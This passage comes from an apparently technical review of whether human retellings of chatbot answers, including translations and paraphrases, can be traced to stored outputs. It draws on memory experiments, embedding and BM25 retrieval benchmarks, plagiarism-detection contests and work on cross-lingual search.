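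GPT-4 labeled which clauses each retelling covered. On 30 retellings of a separate story, its estimates of how often people remembered each clause correlated at 0.94 with the average of three researchers' estimates.

Other participants saw individual clauses, some real and some invented, and had to say whether each had been in the story. If they accepted a share P_h of the real clauses and a share P_f of the invented ones, the share they had actually retained is

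$$\frac{P_h-P_f}{1-P_f}$$

The formula corrects for guessing. For example, someone who accepts 82% of the real clauses and 40% of the invented ones is counted as retaining 70%. The same research group later gave an average of about 70% for these experiments. People wrote down less than they could recognise, and a search can use only what they write.

The number of clauses that people remembered grew in proportion to the length of the story. When they retold the longest story, however, they began to compress it. They wrote only three quarters as many clauses as GPT-4 counted as remembered, because one clause of a retelling could cover several in the source.

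In a shorter story, a boy scout gets cramps during a race by a pier, and the others ignore his shouts until a passer-by grabs him. One participant retold it in 53 words, covering 8 of its 19 clauses. The retelling kept the cramps, the cry for help, the scoutmaster and the rescue, but not the race. Krishna and colleagues found that BM25's detection rate began to level off at close to this length, but their texts were machine paraphrases that kept much more of the source.

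### The random tree model

In *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, Zhong, Can and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for the compression. They assume a reader stores a story as a tree. The top represents the whole story, the next level its main points, and lower levels finer details. The model builds the tree by randomly dividing the story into at most four pieces, then repeatedly dividing each piece in the same way.

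To retell the story, the person starts at the top and works down to the fourth level at most, stopping earlier where a branch ends. Each piece reached this way becomes one clause of the retelling, however much of the story it contains. Zhong and colleagues chose four in both places because it is a common estimate of how many things people can hold in mind at once.

If the tree contains N clauses of the story, with K as the maximum number of pieces and D as the number of levels, the average number of clauses in the retelling is

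$$C=K^{D-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\binom{N}{m}\frac{(-1)^{m+1}}{\binom{m+K-1}{K-1}^{D-1}}$$

The researchers tested the model on 11 stories of 19 to 194 clauses, each retold by 100 people. On average, the retellings covered about half of a story's clauses, so N is roughly half the story's length. The table uses that ratio and sets K and D to 4.

| Clauses in the story | Clauses in the tree (N) | Clauses in the retelling | Clauses summarised by each |
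|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |

A story ten times as long produces a retelling less than four times as long. In the model, a retelling can never exceed 64 clauses. The measured lengths were close to the predictions, even though the researchers had not adjusted the model's parameters, K and D, to fit them. The measurements are less certain for the most abstract clauses, because people's judgements of which parts of the story these summarised often differed from GPT-4's output. A second language model, DeepSeek, matched some clauses differently but produced similar overall statistics.

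If the model is right, searching sentence by sentence should work less well for longer sources, because each clause of the retelling merges more of the source's clauses and so resembles each of them less. But these stories were all of one type, and nobody has tested whether people remember a chatbot's explanation of a topic like inflation in the same way.

### Which clauses people remember

In most of the stories that Georgiou and colleagues studied, people most often remembered the clauses whose embeddings were closest to the embedding of the whole story. They measured closeness as the cosine between embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The correlation between closeness and recall was 0.80 in a story of 19 clauses and 0.58 in one of 32, and it tended to be lower in longer stories.

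This suggests that a retelling's similarity to its source falls less than the loss of text would imply, although the researchers did not measure that similarity. Suppose a story has 20 clauses, ten with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the whole story and ten with 0.3. If a text's embedding is the average of its clauses' embeddings, and the clauses are otherwise about as varied as these figures allow, a retelling that drops half the story and keeps only the ten more similar clauses would score about 0.95 against the source. One that keeps only the other ten would score about 0.84.

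But the clauses most similar to the whole text are also likely to resemble other texts on the subject. As in the worked model of omission, a retelling can stay close to its source yet become just as close to rival texts. This example leaves out the things people add, such as the quarrel in the neighbour story.

### Scoring remembered stories with embeddings

Researchers who study memory loss have started to use embeddings to score retellings automatically. The largest set of scores comes from Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*. They analysed smartphone tests in which 7,268 people, mostly in their sixties, heard or read two short stories and retold each aloud straight away. Participants then named things in a category, as a distraction, before retelling the first story again. Each score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings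 of the story and the retelling, multiplied by 100.

| Group | Retold at once | Retold after the distracting task |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis of memory problems (6,694 people) | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Diagnosis of memory problems or dementia (574 people) | 57.2 | 47.9 |

These scores directly measure how similar human retellings from memory are to their sources. They look close to the 0.76 that Krishna and colleagues reported for two translations of the same paragraph, but they come from a different embedding model, and Ashish and Turner give no scores for unrelated texts. The healthy group's seven-point drop may be partly due to the stories, because the first column averages two stories and the second uses only one.

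People's scores vary enough that any fixed threshold would catch some people's retellings and miss others of the same text. In the healthy group, the standard deviation was 12 points for immediate retellings and 15 points for those after the distracting task, compared with the 10 points assumed in the worked model. If scores are normally distributed, a provider using an arbitrary threshold of 70 on this scale would catch 49% of the immediate retellings and 31% of the later ones.

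In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with human judgement. Their participants read three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime* and retold each aloud. GPT-4 divided the passages and the retellings into events. For each event in a passage, the researchers found the event in the retelling whose embedding correlated most strongly with its own. This correlation is closely related to cosine similarity. A person's total score was the average over all events.

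Two research assistants also rated how well each retelling covered each event, from 0 to 10. The automatic scores correlated moderately with their ratings, at 0.52 to 0.64 depending on the embedding model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the highest correlation, closely followed by LaBSE, a free model. The journal version, *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, mentions other automatic methods that reach about 0.99, but mainly on passages of around 60 words.

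With all four embedding models, retellings scored clearly higher against the passage they came from than against the other two passages. But picking the source from three passages is much easier than finding it in a large collection. Suppose retellings score, on average, three standard deviations higher against their source than against other texts, and all scores are independent and normal with the same spread. The source would then score highest 97% of the time against two other texts, 41% of the time against a thousand, and less than 4% of the time against a million. A measure that is good enough to grade a memory test can therefore be nearly useless for finding an unknown source.

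### After days and weeks

In most of these experiments people retold the text within minutes, but a student may write an essay days after reading a chatbot's answer. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, ran three experiments in which people retold a story on five consecutive days without seeing it again. About 55 people finished all five days in each experiment.

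The researchers measured similarity by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of sentences in one version that have a match in the other. A sentence has a match if some sentence in the other version is more similar to it than any other sentence in its own version is. The second number is how closely the order of the matching sentences agrees. Because the two are multiplied, the results are much lower than typical cosine similarities. The product had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of how similar two versions were.

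In the first experiment, people listened to a 378-word nonsense story. Their first retelling had a similarity of 0.39 to the story, and their retelling on the fifth day had a similarity of 0.29. Most of that drop occurred by the second day. From then on, each retelling had a similarity of about 0.7 to the one before. In the other two experiments, which used stories of about 760 words, similarity to the original did not clearly change after the first retelling.

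A delay of a few days may therefore matter less than the first act of retelling. However, these people practised the story every day and may have come to remember their own previous version better than the original. Someone who reads a text once and first writes about it a week later, without that practice, would probably lose more. Many participants also dropped out. In the first experiment, only 71 of the 199 people who completed the first day completed all five, and those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

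Retellings also stayed closer to the original when the plot was familiar, with a similarity of 0.23 for a story that followed the pattern of "Cinderella" and 0.16 for one with a less familiar plot. By the fifth day, different people's versions of the familiar story were also more alike. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of the familiar story, people largely put it back in order, and their retellings resembled the unshuffled version more than the one they had read. If chatbots tend to write conventional stories, people may remember them well, but a store would also contain many others with the same plot.

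The evidence for longer delays is less directly relevant to retelling AI-generated text. In *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time*, people watched videos of everyday situations and described them immediately, after a day and after a week. The links in meaning between events predicted how many central details people gave, but not how many peripheral ones. *The Narrative Coherence of Autistic Children's Accounts of an Experienced Event* covers the longest delay, but the children were recalling something they had lived through, not a text. Autistic and non-autistic children mentioned an average of 37.8 story elements after two weeks and 28.6 after two months, a drop of about a quarter. No study here reports the cosine similarity between a text and a retelling first written weeks later.

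### Retellings of AI-written stories

GPT-4 wrote six of the eight stories that Georgiou and colleagues used, which makes their experiment one of the few in which people retold AI text from memory. The researchers gave GPT-4 a real person's story and asked for a new one with the same structure but a completely different subject. They collected 555 retellings of the intact versions of these six stories.

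Two of the six show how similar a model's outputs can be. Both begin with the narrator's best friend pushing her into the water. In one, the friend is trying to save her from a bee at a wedding reception, and in the other, the friend wants her to catch a frog on a camping trip. GPT-4 wrote about ten versions from each real story, and the shared template certainly made them more alike than stories requested by separate users would be. Still, if a person remembered only that a friend had pushed the narrator into the water, their retelling would match both stories equally well.

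People may also write more generically after reading AI text, and generic text is the hardest kind to trace to one output by search. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes experiments in which people looked up a subject and then wrote advice about it. Those who had used a chatbot wrote shorter and more generic advice than those who had followed web links, even when both groups saw the same facts. This is only indirect evidence, because they were not asked to retell what they had read.

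Georgiou and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could add the six GPT-4 stories to a large collection of similar ones and measure how often a search using a person's retelling finds the right story. The test would be small, with short texts and almost no delay, but it would replace several of the inferences above with a measurement.

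## Searching a large collection from a recollection

Search researchers regularly run tests in which a person describes something from memory and a program has to find it in a large collection. The targets are mostly films, famous people, places and books, so the results do not show how often a search would find the text behind a retelling. But unlike the memory experiments, these tests include thousands or millions of wrong candidates.

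### Finding a Wikipedia article from a vague memory

The US standards agency NIST runs TREC, a yearly series of search competitions. Its tip-of-the-tongue track deals with people who remember something but not its name. In the 2025 edition, programs received 622 descriptions and had to find the article each one referred to among 6.4 million on Wikipedia (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*).

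People wrote 322 of the descriptions. The organisers took 172 of these from a forum where users ask each other to identify films. For the other 150, NIST assessors looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. When they recognised the subject but couldn't name it, they described it, then checked the article to confirm it was the one they meant. Language models wrote the remaining 300 descriptions. Each model received a summary of an article and instructions to write about it like a forgetful forum user.

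One assessor was trying to name the actor Jerry O'Connell. The assessor remembered seeing him in "tv commercials for casinos maybe" and on a talk show with several women, and was "pretty sure" it wasn't the one with Whoopi Goldberg. Hers is the only name in the description. BM25 doesn't handle negation, so it raises the score of every article that mentions her.

The table shows how often a program's first 1,000 results included the right article, and its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the right article always came first.

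| System | Recall at 1,000 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' embedding baseline | 27% | 0.02 |
| BM25 (the better of two baselines) | 49% | 0.11 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 55% | 0.07 |
| Best system | 91% | 0.63 |

BGE-M3 found more of the articles than BM25 did but ranked them lower. It put the right article in the first ten for only 14% of the descriptions, according to Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi, who submitted the BGE-M3 results (*DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, 2026). The organisers' embedding baseline is a poor guide to embeddings in general because they trained it only for films (NIST, *Runs*, 2025).

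Newer embedding models do better. In *Retriever-Aware Query Rewriting for Tip-Of-The-Tongue Search via Preference Optimization*, Faria and Santos tested Microsoft's Harrier-OSS on the same 622 descriptions. Its recall at 1,000 was 73% with the descriptions as written, and rose to 87% after the researchers trained the model further and had a language model rewrite each description.

### How the best system worked

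The winning system came from a Ricoh laboratory in Beijing. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *SRCB at TREC 2025*, describe its steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turns the description into a list of clues, leaving out filler and correcting the spelling.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares the clues with the first 512 tokens of each article and returns 2,000 candidates. For films, a specially trained version searches only the half million or so articles related to films.
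3. A reranker, which is a model that reads the clues and a candidate together, scores each of the 2,000.
4. DeepSeek-R1 names up to ten articles from its own knowledge, without searching, and the system adds them to the list.
5. DeepSeek-V3 reads the leading candidates side by side and reorders them. For films, GPT-5 then reorders the top four.

The fourth step would not work for stored outputs, because a language model cannot name a text it once wrote for another user. But the step added little. A version without it had a recall of 90% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58, compared with 91% and 0.61 for a similar version with it.

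Knowledge of the subject may still have helped in the other steps. A model that recognises a film from the clues can pick out the right article even if the article doesn't mention those clues. Some of the models may also have seen the forum's questions and answers during training. The winning team said in the entry form for its run, NIST's *scrb-tot-04* (2025), that it could not rule this out. A provider's models would have neither advantage with an ordinary essay.

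#### What reranking adds

Li and colleagues did not measure how much the reranking contributed, but other entries give some idea. One team took the BM25 baseline's 1,000 results for each description and reordered them with a small reranker. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.11 to 0.15, while recall over the 1,000 results stayed the same because reordering did not add or remove any.

Larger language models improved the rankings more in a test by Zhou and colleagues, although its 100 descriptions came from an easier set. Reordering with Gemma 3 27B raised the mean reciprocal rank of BM25's results from 0.30 to 0.51 and of BGE-M3's from 0.15 to 0.34. Reordering with the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, at 1 billion parameters, lowered BM25's score to 0.09. A provider would therefore need a fairly capable model to reorder the top candidates.

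#### What rewriting adds

Rewriting the description can help the first search find articles it would otherwise miss. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) instructed a small model, Mistral 7B, to turn descriptions into keyword searches without adding any facts. For 100 of the test descriptions, BM25 found the right article in its first 1,000 results 45 times with the original wording and 57 times with the rewritten version.

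Seven descriptions in the sample contained false memories. BM25 found three of the seven articles described before rewriting and five afterwards. For five simple requests that named something specific, it found four before and three afterwards. These samples are too small to establish a difference between the two types, but the results suggest that rewriting can also remove a useful word.

Another team had a recall of 76% with BM25. The team's method removes words that are likely to harm the search, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025). Much of what such methods remove is talk about the memory itself, such as where someone saw a film or how sure they are. A student's essay contains little of that, so a provider should expect a smaller gain from rewriting it.

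### Descriptions by people and by models

Recall varied widely with the source of the description, which can't be seen in the pooled results. Zhou and colleagues' best system combined BM25, BGE-M3 and a language model. Its recall at 1,000 was 89% for the assessors' descriptions, 59% for the forum posts and 57% for the descriptions that models wrote.

The assessors probably had an easier task than the forum users, because they had just seen a picture of something they recognised. Forum users may be describing a film they saw decades ago, and many have already tried a search engine without success.

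Before the competition, Zhou and colleagues also tested their methods on two sets of about 140 film descriptions written by people and on a larger set from the previous year, written mostly by models. The table shows recall at 1,000, except for Gemini, which could name at most 20 articles.

| Method | People, first set | People, second set | Largely models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45% | 45% | 77% |
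| BGE-M3 embeddings | 48% | 51% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from its own knowledge | 14% | 17% | 64% |
| All three combined | 50% | 57% | 83% |

BM25 did much better than embeddings on the descriptions written by models, but slightly worse on those written by people. In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps found a similar pattern when they used a small embedding model to reorder BM25's first 100 results. Reordering lowered the share of descriptions with the right article in the first ten results from 52% to 38% on the largely model-written set, but raised it from 18% to 20% on the 2025 test set. They attribute this to the exact names and unusual nouns that models often include in their descriptions, which BM25 matches well and embeddings represent less precisely.

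If that is right, BM25 may have beaten P-SP in the tests of stored-output search partly because those tests used machine paraphrases, which also keep such words. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the people's descriptions were all about films, while the other set also covered landmarks and celebrities. Although Sotic and Kamps call the 2025 test set "real", models wrote nearly half of it. The 2025 descriptions by models were also much harder than the earlier ones, perhaps because they covered more obscure subjects, such as a regional cheese.

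Methods that work on model-written text can fail badly on other text. Zhou and colleagues trained a ranking program mostly on model-written descriptions. It improved the rankings in development but lowered the mean reciprocal rank on the 2025 test set from 0.28 to 0.06.

### How far these descriptions are from retellings

Forum users and assessors describe a film, a person or a place, and most have probably never read the Wikipedia article about it. The article may not contain what they remember, which Li and colleagues found was a common reason their reranker failed. A stored output contains everything a reader could have taken from it, so a retelling should share more with its source than these descriptions share with the Wikipedia articles.

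In other respects, the TREC task is easier than stored-output search. Wikipedia usually has one article for each film, while a provider may store thousands of answers to the same question. As in the 2026 PAN contest, every search also had a right answer in the collection, so the 91% does not measure how many honest essays such a system would flag.

Requests from people trying to remember a book are somewhat closer to retellings, because these people did read a text. Lin, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Complex Queries for Tip-of-the-tongue Retrieval*, collected 14,441 such requests from a forum on the book site Goodreads, along with the book each person eventually accepted as the right one. On average, only 19% of the words in a request also occurred in the book's description on the site, compared with 41% to 58% in six ordinary search benchmarks.

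BM25 did poorly because so few words matched. It placed the right book in its first 100 results for 22.5% of the test requests, compared with 61.3% for Contriever, an embedding model that the researchers had trained further on similar requests. Both results are weak for a collection of only 14,441 books, but the programs searched a short description of each book, not its full text, which would have contained many more of the remembered details.

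### Names and rare details

One of the Goodreads users remembered a novel set in New York that involved a necklace of Marie Antoinette's, with a title like "Social Graces" or "Society Graces". The book was *Social Crimes*, and its description mentions New York and a French countess but not the necklace or Marie Antoinette. Those two very specific details would not have helped BM25 find the description, and the misremembered word "graces" would have favoured other books.

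The BM25 formula shows how much can depend on one word. In its simplest form, the inverse document frequency of a word is the logarithm of the number of texts in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose a name occurs in 50 of the 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, and an ordinary word occurs in every tenth article. Their weights are

$$\ln\frac{6{,}400{,}000}{50}\approx 11.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln 10\approx 2.3$$

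One matching name therefore counts about as much as five matching ordinary words. If the person forgets the name, the search loses that weight, and if they remember the wrong name, as with Whoopi Goldberg, the weight goes to the wrong texts.

Embedding search depends less on any single word than keyword search does, but it also needs specific details. A description of "an actor in commercials" will be close to hundreds of articles about actors, however good the embedding model is. Retelling from memory tends to remove such details, which makes both kinds of search harder. When some details remain, a language model that reads the candidates can weigh them together and discount a detail that doesn't fit. This is probably one reason reranking helped so much at TREC.

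### Stories that share only a plot

A retelling can change all of a story's names and settings and still tell the same story. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested whether programs recognise this kind of similarity. Each test item contains three plot summaries from Wikipedia, each four to eight sentences long. The program has to decide which of the other two stories is closer to the first, and its answer counts as correct if it agrees with human annotators.

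The annotators compared stories by what happens, how they end and their general theme. In an example from their instructions, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. This is compared with two other stories. In the first, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the second, Alex loses a ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and gives it back. The second is closer to Anna's story, even though a purse is more like a backpack than a ring.

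To make the items hard, the organisers chose candidates that an embedding model scored as similar to the first story, and kept only items on which two language models gave different answers. The table shows results on 400 items, where guessing would be right half the time. The programs that used shared words or direct comparison were tested on a different 400 items of the same kind.

| Method | Correct |
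|---|---|
| Shared words | 56.25% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 58.5% |
| story-emb, an embedding model for stories | 63.25% |
| e5 embeddings | 66.75% |
| Best submitted embedding system | 72.0% |
| Best system comparing the stories directly | 78.0% |

The best embedding system had a language model extract the course of action from each summary, then embedded only that with Google's gemini-embedding-001. The second, at 71.25%, used the same embedding model on the stories and adjusted the embeddings afterwards. The third, at 70.5%, was a further-trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B. First and third place differ by only six items, which could easily be due to chance.

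The annotators often disagreed, so no program could be expected to get everything right. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator is right about 78% of the time. The best system that compared stories directly got the same score, by asking a language model about the same stories several times and taking a majority vote. As at TREC, reading the texts together worked better than comparing embeddings made separately for each text.

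The main limitation for stored-output search is that neither candidate has to be a retelling of the first story. The test measures plot similarity, and two people can invent the same plot independently. The organisers also found that embedding systems with higher scores tended to place stories of the same genre close together (correlation 0.67). A provider using such embeddings to find the source of a romance might mostly find other romances.

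### Teaching an embedding model to ignore names

Hatzel and Biemann (2024) introduced the model story-emb in *Story Embeddings*. To give different versions of a story similar embeddings, they trained e5 on pairs of summaries of the same work, taken from Wikipedias in different languages and machine-translated into English. Training placed the two summaries of a work close together and summaries of different works further apart.

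*Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) points out that two summaries of the same film usually contain the same names. A model could therefore pair the summaries simply by matching names, without understanding the plot. To prevent this, Hatzel and Biemann replaced the names with random alternatives, so the model had to rely more on events. The finished model puts less weight on names than e5 does.

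They also tested the model on a collection of known retellings, compiled from existing lists with the help of a language model. This is the closest of the story tests to the real case, since one version derives from another or from a common original. But retellings get listed because someone noticed the resemblance, so the test leaves out those that changed too much for anyone to recognise. These would also be the hardest to find by search.

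On the SemEval items, story-emb did slightly worse than e5, the model it was built from. This does not show that ignoring names was a mistake. The organisers had used story-emb to choose the items, so both candidates were usually stories that it already rated as close. They scored each possible candidate b for a first story a with

$$\text{sim}_{\text{story}}(a,b)-0.5\,\text{sim}_{\text{e5}}(a,b)^{\alpha}$$

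where the first term is the similarity according to story-emb, the second is the similarity according to e5, and α was mostly 1.5 or 2. Subtracting the second term favours stories that resemble each other in plot but not in general content. One candidate was the story with the highest score, and the other came from the top 2% or so. Hatzel and colleagues themselves warn that comparing story-emb with other models on these items may be unfair.

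The training also doesn't teach a model to distinguish a source from another stored story with the same plot. This limitation matters more to a provider, because searching for the source of a retelling requires that distinction. Hatzel and Biemann used unrelated stories as the wrong examples, so their model learned to distinguish a story from others with quite different plots. Sterner and colleagues used harder wrong examples, which had the same characters and setting but a different plot.

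Ignoring names also discards the best evidence when a retelling keeps a name. To avoid this, a provider could store two embeddings of each output, one of the original text and one of the text with names replaced. One SemEval team replaced names with labels such as "Character_A", using the same label each time a character appeared so that the text still showed who did what (*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, 2026). Searching both versions would double the number of chances for an accidental match, but under the worked model's assumptions, that would raise the threshold for 15 million outputs by only about 0.01.

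When a retelling changes the names, storing both embeddings would help only if the retelling keeps the unusual events.

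## Retelling in another language

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in English may write about it in Spanish or Hindi. If they translate it faithfully, the wording changes but the content stays the same. If they retell it freely, they also leave things out and add material of their own. They may also use a translation program to put the answer into another language and back into English, which produces a reworded English text.

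### How a search can cross languages

Without translation, BM25 can match a Spanish text to an English source only through strings that appear in both, mostly numbers and names. Some names also differ between languages. The volcano Krakatoa is Krakatau in German, and BM25 treats the two spellings as unrelated words. If the languages use different scripts, little besides digits can match. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the first 100 results of BM25 and an embedding search in a multilingual collection. BM25's results were mostly in the language of the query, while the embedding search returned many in other languages.

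Multilingual embedding models can do this because their developers train them on translations. The developers of LaBSE, one of the models that Panela and colleagues used to score memory tests, trained it to rank the right translation of a sentence above other candidates, according to Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*. In a common form of such training, the model receives n sentences x₁ to xₙ with their translations y₁ to yₙ, and the developers adjust it to reduce

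$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(x_i,y_j)/\tau}}$$

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and τ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when a sentence is much more similar to its own translation than to the other candidates. For example, if the right translation scores 0.6, the only other candidate scores 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the fraction is 0.88.

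During training, a translation only has to score higher than the other candidates, so its embedding can still differ from the original's. If the other candidates are about unrelated subjects, as they were for story-emb, the model also gets little training in distinguishing the correct match from similar texts. Newer models such as multilingual-E5 add training for search. Most of the models Goworek and colleagues tested cover about 100 languages, but they align translations much better in some languages than in others.

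### Machine translations, corrected and uncorrected

The 2011 PAN contest included passages translated from German or Spanish and inserted into English documents. Potthast, Eiselt and colleagues (2011) report the results in *Overview of the 3rd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*. The table shows how the best program did on several kinds of reused passage.

| Kind of passage | Share of reused text found | Share of flagged text that was reused |
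|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, same language | 97% | 97% |
| Machine translation | 88% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a person, same language | 33% | 99% |
| Machine translation corrected by a person | 26% | 69% |

The program found nearly all the machine-translated text but only about a quarter of the text that a person had corrected. This is probably because the programs typically translated non-English documents into English before comparing them, often with Google Translate. If the organisers' translator and the program's translator chose similar words, the task was little harder than matching copies. A person's corrections would have removed much of that similarity in wording.

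These programs predate multilingual embeddings, so the 26% can't be used to predict how a modern search would perform. It does suggest that tests on raw machine translation can be far too easy. Only about 600 of the 61,064 cases (1%) were corrected passages, and nobody wrote those from scratch.

#### There and back

For the 2013 and 2014 contests, PAN's organisers passed English passages through up to three other languages and back into English. They used three different translation services in each chain, because a single service often returned almost the original text.

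Potthast and colleagues reported in 2014 that the best program that year found 89% of text translated out of English and back, compared with 86% of randomly altered text and 41% of summaries. A simple baseline that depended on longer runs of identical wording found only 9% of the translated text. Translation there and back therefore behaves much like machine paraphrase, breaking up phrases but keeping the content and many of the words. Since the final text is in English again, an embedding search doesn't have to compare languages. However, no person reworded the text in this test, and someone who edits the result by hand may change it much more.

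### People writing Hindi answers from English articles

The closest test to a person retelling a text in another language is a small 2011 competition, which Barrón-Cedeño, Rosso and colleagues (2013) describe in *PAN@FIRE*. The design followed Clough and Stevenson's collection of Wikipedia rewrites, but had volunteers write in Hindi. They wrote short answers to questions about computer science and tourism. For near copies, they had to machine-translate text from the English article. They could also use machine translation for light revisions, but not for heavy ones. For the remaining answers, they could not look at Wikipedia. The competing programs then had to find the source of each answer among 5,032 English Wikipedia articles.

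In 2011, one team translated each of the 190 test answers into English and returned the most similar article. It found 82% of the sources (recall at 1). But it named a source for every answer, including those that had none, and only 48% of its answer-article pairs counted as correct. The team that best balanced recall and precision searched for key phrases from the translated answers. It found 75% of the sources, and 57% of its pairs were correct.

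The published scores imply that the organisers counted 112 reused answers, although they list 146. The difference of 34 matches the number of near copies, so the organisers may have left those out of the scoring. If so, the 82% applies only to light and heavy revisions, which makes it more relevant to human retelling. It would also mean that the programs were correct more often than the published scores indicate.

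Another team's results show how much depended on names and technical terms. The team looked up the Hindi words in a bilingual dictionary instead of translating whole texts, and found 58% of the sources. It found 80% when it also spelled out the words missing from the dictionary in Latin letters. Such words are often names and technical terms, which the earlier sections identified as the best evidence of a source.

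The same team then added a minimum similarity score, which removed 35 of its 190 pairs and lowered recall to 61%. By my calculation, 22 of the 35 removed pairs were correct.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues urge caution about the good results, because volunteers and competitors often used the same translation software. They don't give separate results for light and heavy revisions, so we can't tell how well the competitors' programs did on the answers that people wrote without translation software. As in the TREC task, Wikipedia also contained few articles that closely resembled the true source.

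### Matching posts to fact-checked claims

A larger and more recent test uses much shorter texts. Fact-checkers often want to know whether somebody, perhaps in another country, has already checked a claim circulating on social media. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, a competition run by Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), programs received social media posts and had to find the matching claim in a database of fact-checks. The claims are usually one-sentence summaries.

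In one example, a German post argues that elections keep an "occupation statute" in force, and the matching claim from a fact-checker is "Germany is an occupied country." People wrote both texts, and the claim drops nearly all of the post's wording, so this is closer to free retelling than to translation. Unlike someone retelling a single text, though, the fact-checker summarised an idea that many posts may share.

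The table shows how often the first ten results included a matching claim. In the same-language test, programs searched only claims in the language of the post. In the mixed test, they searched about 272,000 claims in all languages.

| System | Same language | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best submitted system | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Multilingual-E5, original texts | 85.9% | 63.7% |
| BM25, texts translated into English | 81.2% | 60.3% |
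| GTR-T5, an English embedding model, texts translated into English | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The mixed test understates how hard it is to match posts to claims across languages, because 36% of its post-claim pairs are in the same language. If multilingual-E5 found those pairs about as often as it found pairs in the first test, it found only about half of the cross-language pairs. By the same calculation, the best system found about 80% of them. The results also depend more on some languages than others, because 44% of the pairs match a Hindi post with an English claim.

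The two tests differ in more than language. BM25 used English translations in both and still lost 21 points, almost as many as multilingual-E5. The larger database and weaker translations may account for part of both losses. GTR-T5 also used translations but lost less than three points, so the larger database did not hurt every method.

### Translating before searching

Translation is necessary for BM25 but seems to be largely a convenience with an embedding model. Peng and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between good systems that translated everything into English and good systems that used multilingual embeddings on the original texts. The leaders of the mixed test included one system of each kind, and the translating system scored 81.0% and the multilingual one 82.5%.

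Searching with both the original text and its English translation improved one team's results when the post and the claim were in the same language, but often worsened them when the languages differed.

Goworek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using search queries, not retellings, in up to 14 languages and documents in up to 26. Embedding models trained for search across languages consistently beat BM25 and gained little when the researchers translated the documents into English. A better translator might have helped more. They used an open translation model because DeepL, the best commercial service they tried, was too expensive and limited the number of requests.

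None of these experiments compares the same human retelling before and after translation, so they don't show how much recall translation restores. The Hindi answers show that searching after translation can work well, at least when the store is small and a translation program helped to write many of the texts.

A provider would also want to translate the submitted text rather than the stored outputs. If someone submits an essay in Spanish and the store contains ten languages, the provider would translate that one essay at most nine times, instead of translating every output the model has ever written.

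### Why texts in the same language score higher

Multilingual embeddings represent the language of a text as well as its meaning. Two Chinese texts on different subjects can therefore have a higher similarity score than a Chinese text and its English translation, an effect researchers call language bias.

A small addition to the worked model shows the effect. Suppose that a share λ of an embedding's squared length depends only on the language, and that the language parts of different languages are at right angles to each other and to the meaning. If two texts have a similarity of c in meaning, their cosine is

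$$\text{same language: }\lambda+(1-\lambda)c\qquad\text{different languages: }(1-\lambda)c$$

If λ were 0.2, for example, a perfect translation would score 0.80 against its source. A text in the source's language that only covers the same subject, with a similarity of 0.7 in meaning, would score 0.76. If its similarity in meaning were above 0.75, it would score higher than the translation.

#### How large the bias is

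In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the bias using two collections of passages in several languages. They mixed all the versions together and searched them with questions. In the first, Belebele, the right answers to each question were the same passage in ten languages. They used multilingual-E5 and looked at the first 20 results.

For a Chinese question, these results included on average 17 wrong passages in Chinese and 0.4 in the other nine languages together. The other 2.6 or so were among the ten right passages. If they always included the Chinese version, the search found about 18% of the versions in other languages. The same calculation gives about 69% for English questions.

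The next table shows the share of right passages, in all languages, among the first 20 results.

| Language of the question | Belebele | Belebele, after correction | XQuAD | XQuAD, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 75% | 91% | 92% |
| Spanish | 66% | 73% | 87% | 92% |
| Hindi | 33% | 41% | 78% | 90% |
| Chinese | 26% | 68% | 48% | 91% |
| Russian | 18% | 20% | 89% | 95% |

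The correction uses a network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Kim and colleagues removed the features that were active for at least 99.9% of the texts in a language and then rebuilt the embedding. The correction can be applied to embeddings that a provider has already stored and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per embedding, but it works only if the language of every text is known.

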